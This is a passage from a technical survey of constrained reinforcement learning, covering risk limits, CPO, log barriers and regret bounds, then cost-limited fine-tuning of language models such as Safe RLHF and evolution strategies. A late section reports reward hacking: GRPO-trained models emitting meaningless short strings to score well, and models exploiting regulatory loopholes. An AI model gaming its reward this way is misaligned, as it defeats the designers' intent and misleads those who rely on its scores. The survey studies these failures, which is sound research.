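| CVaR | (C − y)⁺/(1 − α) | y | The cost that a share 1 − α of episodes exceed |
| Mean-variance | (1 − 2κy)C + κC² | κy² | The expected cost |
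| Chance | 1 if C ≥ n, otherwise 0 | 0 | Not needed |

The auxiliary number y makes the variance easier to estimate. Var[C] contains the square of the expected cost, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. For a fixed y, the formula contains only averages of C and C², and sampled episodes give unbiased estimates of both.

These measures cover the randomness of the actions, the environment and, with parameter-based exploration, the draw of the policy parameters. Montenegro and colleagues believe they were the first to impose risk limits on parameter-based exploration. The extra randomness can make the same limit much more restrictive. The table gives the highest p that each limit allows in the 100-step example, where p is also the return per step.

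| Limit | Random actions | Random choice between "always A" and "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean plus half the variance at most 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average of the worst 10 per cent at most 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| At most 5 per cent of episodes above 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Under the CVaR limit, exploring with random actions keeps four fifths of the return, while exploring with the hyperpolicy keeps a tenth. The return is lost because the limit protects individual training episodes from bad draws. If the user switches the parameter noise off after training, the deployed policy no longer risks a bad draw of parameters, so the limit may have been stricter than deployment required.

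Risk limits also make the gradient harder to estimate. GPOMDP requires a total that can be split into per-step terms. CVaR and chance constraints depend on the total for the whole episode, so the action-based version of C-PG must use REINFORCE for them. For mean-variance, it can use the GPOMDP form for part of the estimate. This restriction doesn't affect the parameter-based version, which has only one score per episode. In both versions, a CVaR limit on the worst 5 per cent of episodes means that the cost gradient is estimated from about five episodes in a batch of 100.

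These features also explain why C-PG's convergence theorem does not generally extend to risk limits. CVaR has a kink at C = y, so the Lagrangian may not be differentiable. The usual proofs of gradient domination require the objective to be a sum of rewards, and the variance of a total is not such a sum.

The one-step example shows how domination can fail. With a mean-variance limit of 0.4, κ = 2 and λ = 1, the Lagrangian is

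−p + p + 2p(1 − p) − 0.4 = 2p(1 − p) − 0.4.

The Lagrangian is highest at p = 0.5, where its slope is zero, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1. Training y as well does not help, because both slopes are zero at p = y = 0.5. If a run starts there with exact gradients and a multiplier of 1, the policy gradient is zero, although every other policy has a lower Lagrangian.

### Risk limits on simulated robots

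Montenegro and colleagues tested the risk limits on the simulated robot Swimmer, running 3,000 iterations of 100 episodes, with 100 steps per episode. Each action has two components, which should stay between −1 and 1. The simulator clips any action outside that range and assigns a cost equal to its distance from the range.

They limited the expected cost, the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent and the mean plus half the variance to 50 each. The chance constraint allowed at most 5 per cent of episodes to cost 50 or more. In each of five runs, they recorded the costs of 100 episodes after training.

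The hyperpolicies stayed below the cost limit in every case. All three risk constraints led to lower costs than the constraint on expected cost, and CVaR led to the lowest. For the action-based version, CVaR and chance constraints made little difference. The mean-variance constraint reduced its costs the most, but the resulting policy performed poorly. The other policies and hyperpolicies earned similar returns.

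On Hopper, the pattern was less consistent. The hyperpolicies again had lower costs under risk limits, but those trained with CVaR or mean-variance limits earned low returns. The action-based version had its lowest costs with the chance constraint, and its costs were higher with the mean-variance limit than with the limit on expected cost.

These tests don't establish that parameter-based exploration is safer, partly because the noise levels were so different. On Swimmer, the action noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the parameter noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. If a policy's noiseless action is always zero, action noise in both components overshoots the permitted range by about 0.31 per step on average, or 31 per episode, which is more than half the limit. Parameter noise shifts each component of the action by 0.1 times the length of the state vector, so the state vector would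 need a length of 10 to have the same effect. The action-based policies therefore had much less room to reduce their costs. The recorded costs also come from trained policies, so they don't measure the costs of the 300,000 training episodes.

### CPO: a bound for each update

C-PG lets the policy exceed the limits and uses the multipliers to bring it back. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), is designed to keep every policy in the run close to feasible. At each update, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost meets the limit and whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The policies that meet the divergence condition form the trust region.

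*TRC* (2023), which uses trust regions for CVaR limits, writes out CPO's estimated cost of a candidate policy π' as

cost of π + (1/(1 − γ)) E[(π'(a | s)/π(a | s)) A_C(s, a)].

Here A_C is the advantage function for the cost, and the average is over states and actions from the current policy π. CPO can therefore assess π' without running it. Such estimates match the true return and cost in value and gradient at π' = π, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. They become less accurate as π' moves away from π, because π' visits different states. The trust region limits this error.

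Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that provably improves the return and satisfies the constraints. It penalises any change in the policy, and at discount factors close to 1 the penalty is so steep that the steps become too small to be practical. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region, which permits larger steps but weakens the guarantee. The cost of the new policy is then at most

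b + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07.

In the one-step example, the new policy can't change which states the agent visits, so the estimates are exact. Starting from p = 0.2 with δ = 0.01, CPO moves to about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, then stops at exactly 0.4. CPO is less reliable when costs are sampled. At p = 0.4, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.05, so an update meant to land on the limit exceeds it about half the time. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) note in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* that CPO's guarantee relies on exact gradients.

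The bound also requires the trust region to contain a policy that meets the estimated limit, which is certain if the starting policy is feasible. CPO has no guaranteed rate of convergence to the best feasible policy, so its sample complexity can't be compared with C-PG's.

### Safe policy gradients: a return that never falls

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli use a different notion of safety in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2022). They assume that a single reward covers both goals and dangers, and they require that no update lowers the expected return. If the return has smoothness constant L and gradient g, an exact gradient step of size η raises it by at least

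η(1 − Lη/2) ‖g‖²,

which is positive for η below 2/L. With sampled gradients, the estimation error has to be smaller than the gradient itself. This takes at least on the order of V/‖g‖² episodes, where V is the variance of a single-episode estimate. The method chooses the step size and batch size together so that each update improves the return with high probability.

The guarantee holds for any starting policy, but it ensures only that later policies perform no worse than that one. Each update also needs more episodes near an optimum, where the gradient is small. With V = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, each update takes on the order of 10,000 episodes.

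The return can improve while a separate cost exceeds its limit. Suppose the designer of the two-action example subtracts half the cost from the reward. The combined return is then 0.5p, so an agent that starts at p = 0.2 improves it at every update until it always plays A. Its expected cost passes the limit of 0.4 on the way and ends at 1. The method keeps the cost within its limit only if the designer has already given the cost the right weight in the reward, and the limit was meant to avoid having to choose that weight.

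### Log barriers: every policy feasible

Log-barrier methods add a term to the objective that grows without bound as a cost approaches its limit. In the notation for costs, they minimise

J_0(θ) − η Σ log(b_i − J_i(θ)),

where η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. The gradient of this function is the gradient of a Lagrangian whose multipliers are η/(b_i − J_i), so the price of a cost rises automatically as the slack shrinks.

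In the two-action example, the barrier objective has its minimum at p = 0.4 − η. With η = 0.05, this is p = 0.35, where the barrier's implied multiplier is 0.05/0.05 = 1, the optimal value. C-PG's ridge penalty of the same strength puts the optimum at 0.45. Both methods have a bias of 0.05, but the barrier's is on the safe side of the limit.

A barrier alone doesn't keep the run safe, because a single large step can jump over it. Usmanova and colleagues solved this problem for general optimisation in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, LB-SGD, estimates the slack and slope of each constraint and limits the step using cautious confidence bounds on both. In the example with exact values, one rule prevents p from covering more than half the remaining slack in one update, and another shortens steps where the barrier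 is steep. With η = 0.05 and a start at p = 0.2, the first four updates move p to 0.275, 0.298, 0.312 and 0.320. The algorithm stops after 24 updates at p = 0.349, without ever exceeding 0.35.

Usmanova and colleagues proved that their policies stay feasible with high probability, but they proved convergence only to a stationary point. Ni and Kamgarpour extended the convergence result to global convergence for CMDPs. In a single run of their method, every policy meets the limits with high probability, and the last policy's return is within order ε of the best, apart from an error of order √ε_bias for what the policy class can't represent. The method learns from ordinary episodes and doesn't need a simulator that can start in any chosen state.

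The theorem has four main requirements.

- The user must supply a starting policy that meets every limit with some slack. Slater's condition in its usual form only requires that such a policy exists.
- Near the limits, some direction of parameter change must reduce all the nearly violated costs at once, at a rate of at least ℓ. Without this, the run can come within about e^(−1/η) of a limit. At η = 0.05 this is about two billionths, and the number of episodes required for an accurate gradient estimate grows as the inverse fourth power of the slack.
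- The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix must stay above a positive constant. This relaxed form of Fisher non-degeneracy ignores directions that leave the policy unchanged, so it permits the redundant parameters of a softmax table. It still fails if the policy can approach a deterministic one.
- The policy class must fit the advantage functions of the reward and every cost well.

The sample complexity is of order 1/ε⁶, because the barrier strength η is of order ε and the run takes about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε⁴ episodes each. The batches are large because the best policy lies close to the constraint limit, where a small error in the estimated slack causes a large error in the weight the barrier puts on the constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the conservative version of NPG-PD, which needs order 1/ε⁴ samples but only guarantees zero violation on average. They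 attribute the additional factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration. C-PG with ψ = 1 also needs order 1/ε⁶ samples and doesn't guarantee feasibility during training, but it doesn't need a safe starting policy.

The constants make the sample bound much larger than one would expect from its exponent. For m constraints, the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^(10 + 12m). With γ = 0.9 and one constraint, this factor is 10²², and each further constraint multiplies it by 10¹². Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration inherently needs so many samples or a better analysis could reduce the number.

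In a gridworld with a softmax policy, LB-SGD, which sets its step sizes from the data, kept every policy feasible and needed fewer samples than RPG-PD to find the optimal policy. RPG-PD and an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size also stayed feasible, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. This is a serious drawback on a real system because each failed setting may violate the constraint.

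### Counting violations without offsetting them

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, allow violations but bound their total over the whole run. They distinguish two ways to add up the excess cost of K episodes:

weak regret = Σ (J_1(π_k) − b)

strong regret = Σ (J_1(π_k) − b)⁺.

Weak regret, unlike strong regret, lets slack in one episode offset excess in another. In the earlier 100-update run of NPG-PD, the total violation was −1.2 by the weak measure and 22 by the strong one. Müller and colleagues apply the same distinction to the shortfall in return.

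A last-iterate theorem with a rate gives a crude bound on strong regret if the guarantee also holds for every later policy in the run. For C-PG with ψ = 1, the guarantee begins after order 1/ε⁶ episodes. Before then, each episode can add a constant amount of excess, and afterwards it adds at most order ε. The total over K episodes is therefore of order 1/ε⁶ + Kε. Setting ε = K^(−1/7) minimizes this order, giving K^(6/7). This bound is an inference from the published rate, which assumes gradient domination and multipliers that start near their best values. At a million episodes, the average excess per episode would be about 0.14, ignoring constants.

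Müller and colleagues study finite problems in which the agent has no simulator and knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. Their algorithm uses the same kind of entropy and ridge regularisation as RPG-PD, because an oscillating policy cannot have small strong regret. It estimates a model from its data and explores optimistically, overestimating the value of actions it has rarely tried. They extend the last-iterate analysis to several constraints and replace RPG-PD's projection with a simple formula. The theorem assumes that some policy has slack, but the agent doesn't have to know one.

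The resulting strong regret grows as K^0.93 for both return and cost. This is slower than K, so the average excess per episode tends to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, the average is 0.38 after a million episodes and takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes to fall to 0.1. Stradi and colleagues later reduced the growth to √K, also with a policy-optimisation method for finite problems, which would give an average of 0.001 after a million episodes. In Müller and colleagues' tests on simple environments, the strong regret of their algorithm levelled off, while that of unregularised methods did not.

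A known safe policy can reduce the early violations. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an earlier paper by Müller and others, describes an algorithm that follows such a policy for K' episodes before it begins optimistic exploration. These episodes add nothing to the constraint regret and lose at most K'H of return, where H is the number of steps per episode and each reward is at most 1. Müller and colleagues think this algorithm requires too much computation.

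| Method | Guarantee during training | Starting requirement | Cost in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Each update exceeds the limit by a bounded amount, given exact gradients | A feasible policy | No convergence rate |
| Safe policy gradients | With high probability, no update lowers the return | Any policy | At least order V/‖g‖² episodes per update |
| Log barrier | With high probability, every policy meets the limits | A known policy with slack | 1/ε⁶ |
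| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Strong regret grows as K^0.93 | Some policy has slack, but the agent need not know it | About 1/ε¹⁴ episodes for an average excess of ε |

The guarantees about costs limit only expected costs, so individual episodes can far exceed the limit even in a run that meets the log-barrier guarantee at every update.

All four results are for action-based exploration. The feasibility part of the log-barrier proof assumes only smooth costs, reliable estimates, a safe start, a way back from the limit and a bounded score. It could probably be adapted to hyperpolicies, but Gaussian noise doesn't have a bounded score. Cauchy noise does, but it often draws parameters far from the centre, and in the linear controller those draws make the state grow without bound. The part of the proof that shows the last policy is nearly optimal needs gradient domination, which is again the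 obstacle for hyperpolicies.

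## Constrained training and parameter exploration in language models

Developers also use policy gradients to fine-tune language models, and some developers set a limit on harmful output. The model is the policy and the prompt is the state. Researchers usually treat a whole response as the action, so an episode has a single step. In most of this work, they explore through actions, by sampling different responses. Since 2025, researchers have also explored by perturbing all of a model's billions of weights.

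### From human feedback to a cost limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R that scores responses to match these preferences. The modelled probability that a person prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first response's score minus the second's, so z = 1 gives a probability of 73 per cent. Training then adjusts the language model to raise its average score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this training.

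Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not affect the comparisons. A cost limit needs a fixed zero, which *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets using safety labels. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model C fits both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so a positive score means "harmful". The CMDP is to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below −d, where d sets how strict the limit is.

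Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every response, then replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. The change matters more here than in most CMDPs because safe responses have negative costs. If four responses in five have a cost of −1 and the fifth has a cost of 4, the average is 0, so the model meets the limit d = 0 even though a fifth of its responses are harmful.

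### Safe RLHF in practice

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ. It updates the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the combined loss, which divides the weighted sum of reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, reward therefore has a weight of one tenth and cost has a weight of nine tenths.

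The multiplier update also differs from the ones in the convergence proofs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, gives it as

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C(θ_k),

where J_C is the excess cost, estimated by a moving average, and α is a step size. This keeps λ positive, but a small λ reacts slowly. For small steps, the change in λ is proportional to λ², so the same excess moves λ a hundredth as far at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. The moving average delays the reaction further.

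Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to the language model Alpaca-7B. They trained new reward and cost models for each round, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These figures reflect the new data as well as the constraint, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

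In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier by training models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with very low or very high weights did well on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, still preferred the results of the adjusted multiplier. This doesn't rule out fixed weights in general, since the seven values may not include the best one.

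### Solving for the multiplier first

With the divergence penalty, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, as it does with entropy regularisation. If the developers place no restriction on the class of policies, it is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. In the two-action example with a reference policy of p = 0.5, this is the earlier curve p(λ) with β in place of τ. Unlike τ, however, β belongs to the stated objective, so it can stay fixed.

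*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to find the multiplier before training the model. The method samples responses from the reference model, scores them once and searches for the λ at which the reweighted responses meet the limit. In the example with β = 0.1, about half the sampled responses are A, and raising λ from 0 lowers their weighted share until it reaches 0.4 at λ = 1.04. The method then trains the model once with λ fixed. This avoids the oscillation of primal-dual methods, which comes from updating the policy and multiplier in response to each other.

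This search is the dual problem. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent solves it and that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step near the optimum. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that no constraint duplicates another, and that the averages are exact. Estimating the averages from samples can be unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is 1 higher than another's receives about 22,000 times the weight, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

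Their tests used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight safety margins, measured relative to the reference model, the predicted improvement was close to the improvement after training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their models also offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the first-round Safe RLHF model. A well-chosen fixed multiplier can therefore compete with an adjusted one, although the multiplier isn't the only difference, because they trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to preference pairs by supervised learning.

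Other successors changed the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method keeps the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off when the model generates text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on the reward shortfall and constraint violation, but leaves parameterised policies to future work because they can make the problem non-convex.

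### A last-iterate theorem for RLHF

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply optimism to constrained RLHF in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Their method uses the same pattern of predicted and actual steps as OPG-PD. For unrestricted policies and exact updates, they prove that the last pair's distance from the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem requires slack, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0.

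Li and colleagues extend the result to parameterised policies, but the last policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of this neighbourhood includes a term proportional to ε_approx/p_min², where ε_approx is the error in each parameter update and p_min is the smallest probability of any response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so p_min can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Ignoring constants, the term falls below 1 only if the update error is below about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. The bound therefore gives no information about a real language model.

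The proof has two further gaps for neural networks. It assumes that the set of policies the network can express is convex, although the stated assumption is only that the set of parameters is convex. It also treats a natural-gradient step as the exact solution of the policy update, when in general the step only approximates it.

In a one-state problem with two actions, the ordinary primal-dual method diverged and the optimistic method converged. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models, choosing steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and scored higher on both reward and safety, while the ordinary version became less safe. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline.

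The version they ran also differs from the one in the theorem. It updates the policy with PPO-style clipping, and they describe optimism only for the multiplier, with 2g_t − g_{t−1} applied to ln λ. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that an optimistic multiplier alone is not enough in general, but here the divergence penalty can provide the missing damping. This may explain why the simplified version worked, but no theorem covers that version.

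### Evolution strategies on billions of weights

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models by perturbing all their weights. At each update, the algorithm creates N = 30 copies of the model, adds independent Gaussian noise σε_n to the weights of each and measures their rewards. It then changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n,

where Z_n is the reward of copy n minus the average, divided by the standard deviation across the 30 copies. Each copy always chooses its most probable next token, so only the weights are random. This is PGPE with a deterministic policy and fixed noise, apart from the rescaling of the rewards.

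A noise vector for seven billion weights is as large as the model itself, so the algorithm stores only the random seed that generated it. It regenerates the noise layer by layer to perturb the model, then to restore it, and later to compute the update. The method needs no backpropagation, which saves a lot of memory.

Qiu and colleagues first tested evolution strategies (ES) on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. They compared ES with two action-based methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. Every method had the same number of training evaluations, and PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each model. The table shows results for four of the seven models, with GRPO using groups of 30 responses.

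| Accuracy on Countdown (%) | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A later replication disputes the size of this lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used the same ES code with a different GRPO implementation on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. ES came within three to four percentage points of GRPO but did not significantly outperform it on Countdown. The paper also argues that ES makes models lose earlier abilities.

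Even equal performance is far better than the bounds for PGPE suggest. For seven billion parameters, σ = 0.0015 and an error of 0.1, the earlier formula d_Θ²/(σ⁴ε³) gives about 10³⁴ episodes, but a run of 1,000 updates tries only 30,000 perturbed models. If the reward were linear over the range of the noise, the component of each update along the gradient would be only about 1/15,000 of the update's length, and the rest of the update would be random movement. Such an update can still help if most directions hardly affect behaviour. Qiu and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation, citing evidence that fine-tuning depends on relatively few directions, but have not tested it.

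*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two kinds of exploration. Its algorithm, ESRL, draws one response from each perturbed model and scores the responses by majority vote. It then makes the better responses more likely under a single unperturbed model. This update doesn't follow the PGPE gradient, and it would follow the action-based gradient only if the algorithm also corrected for the responses having come from the perturbed models.

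### Reward hacking and harmful output

Qiu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers intended. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, regardless of content. With a divergence penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. ES showed no such behaviour in four runs per setting, even without a penalty. At similar rewards of about 0.92 and 0.91, the ES model diverged from the original by 0.81 on average, and the GRPO model by 1.59.

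A possible reason is that ES maximises the average reward of many nearby models. If a trick works only at very particular weights, most perturbed copies lose it and score badly. ES could still learn a trick that survives the noise. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and Qiu and colleagues did not set a cost limit or measure harmful output.

In principle, C-PG's parameter-based version could add a constraint by scoring each copy of the model for cost as well as reward. A bad parameter sample would affect that copy's responses to every prompt in the batch. During ordinary fine-tuning, those responses go to a scoring model or an annotator, so violations during training matter less than they do on a robot. They matter more if the model can run code or contact other systems while it trains.

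### Where no guarantee applies

No last-iterate theorem covers the final model in any of these language-model experiments. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for the multiplier comes closest, but they then train a neural network, which may not reach the policy in the formula.

Two common assumptions, coverage and Slater's condition, hold fairly easily. Developers choose the training prompts, so every prompt in the set can start an episode, and coverage holds if the action is a whole response. Slater's condition is plausible because a model that refuses every risky request usually satisfies the limit with room to spare. But the limit applies only to the average over the training prompts, and users may send very different ones.

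Proofs of gradient domination for general policies usually assume Fisher non-degeneracy. Many language models violate this assumption because their Fisher matrix is exactly singular, as it is for a softmax table. If the final layer, which scores each token, has its own weights, adding the same vector to every token's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. ES, like any method with a Gaussian hyperpolicy, avoids this problem, but in its case the known argument for gradient domination would require the Lagrangian to be nearly linear in billions of weights.

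The updates don't meet the theorems' assumptions either. In PPO, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than the clipping range, so the gradient estimate is biased. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each parameter, which the proofs don't cover. In ES, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps each update about the same length even near an optimum, so the weights may not converge if α is fixed. With α = 0.00075 and 30 copies, a typical weight moves by about 0.00014 per update.

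Every theorem bounds the cost that the algorithm measures, which for language models comes from a learned model. Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the reward and safety models cause proportional errors in the result, but they measure those errors on responses from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one response once in 10,000 times, and the cost model underestimates its cost by 10. The root-mean-square error over pairs of responses is only about 0.14. At β = 0.1, if this response's combined score is 0.92 higher than that of the other responses, it makes up half of the trained model's output, and the average cost is 5 higher than the cost model's estimate.

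A larger multiplier can't correct harm that the cost model misses. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a related result for models trained by reinforcement learning that discover loopholes in regulations. Scaling the penalty terms by factors from 0 to 20 left the share of loopholes found largely unchanged. The most effective defence during training was sampling at a lower temperature, which cut that share from 0.70 to 0.57 by reducing exploration.

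The cost model in Safe RLHF was also too inaccurate to verify a low rate of harm. The version that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation misclassified about 14 per cent of test responses. People judged 2.45 per cent of the final model's responses harmful. If the cost model misclassified those responses at the same rate as the test responses, its mistakes would outnumber the harmful responses by nearly six to one.
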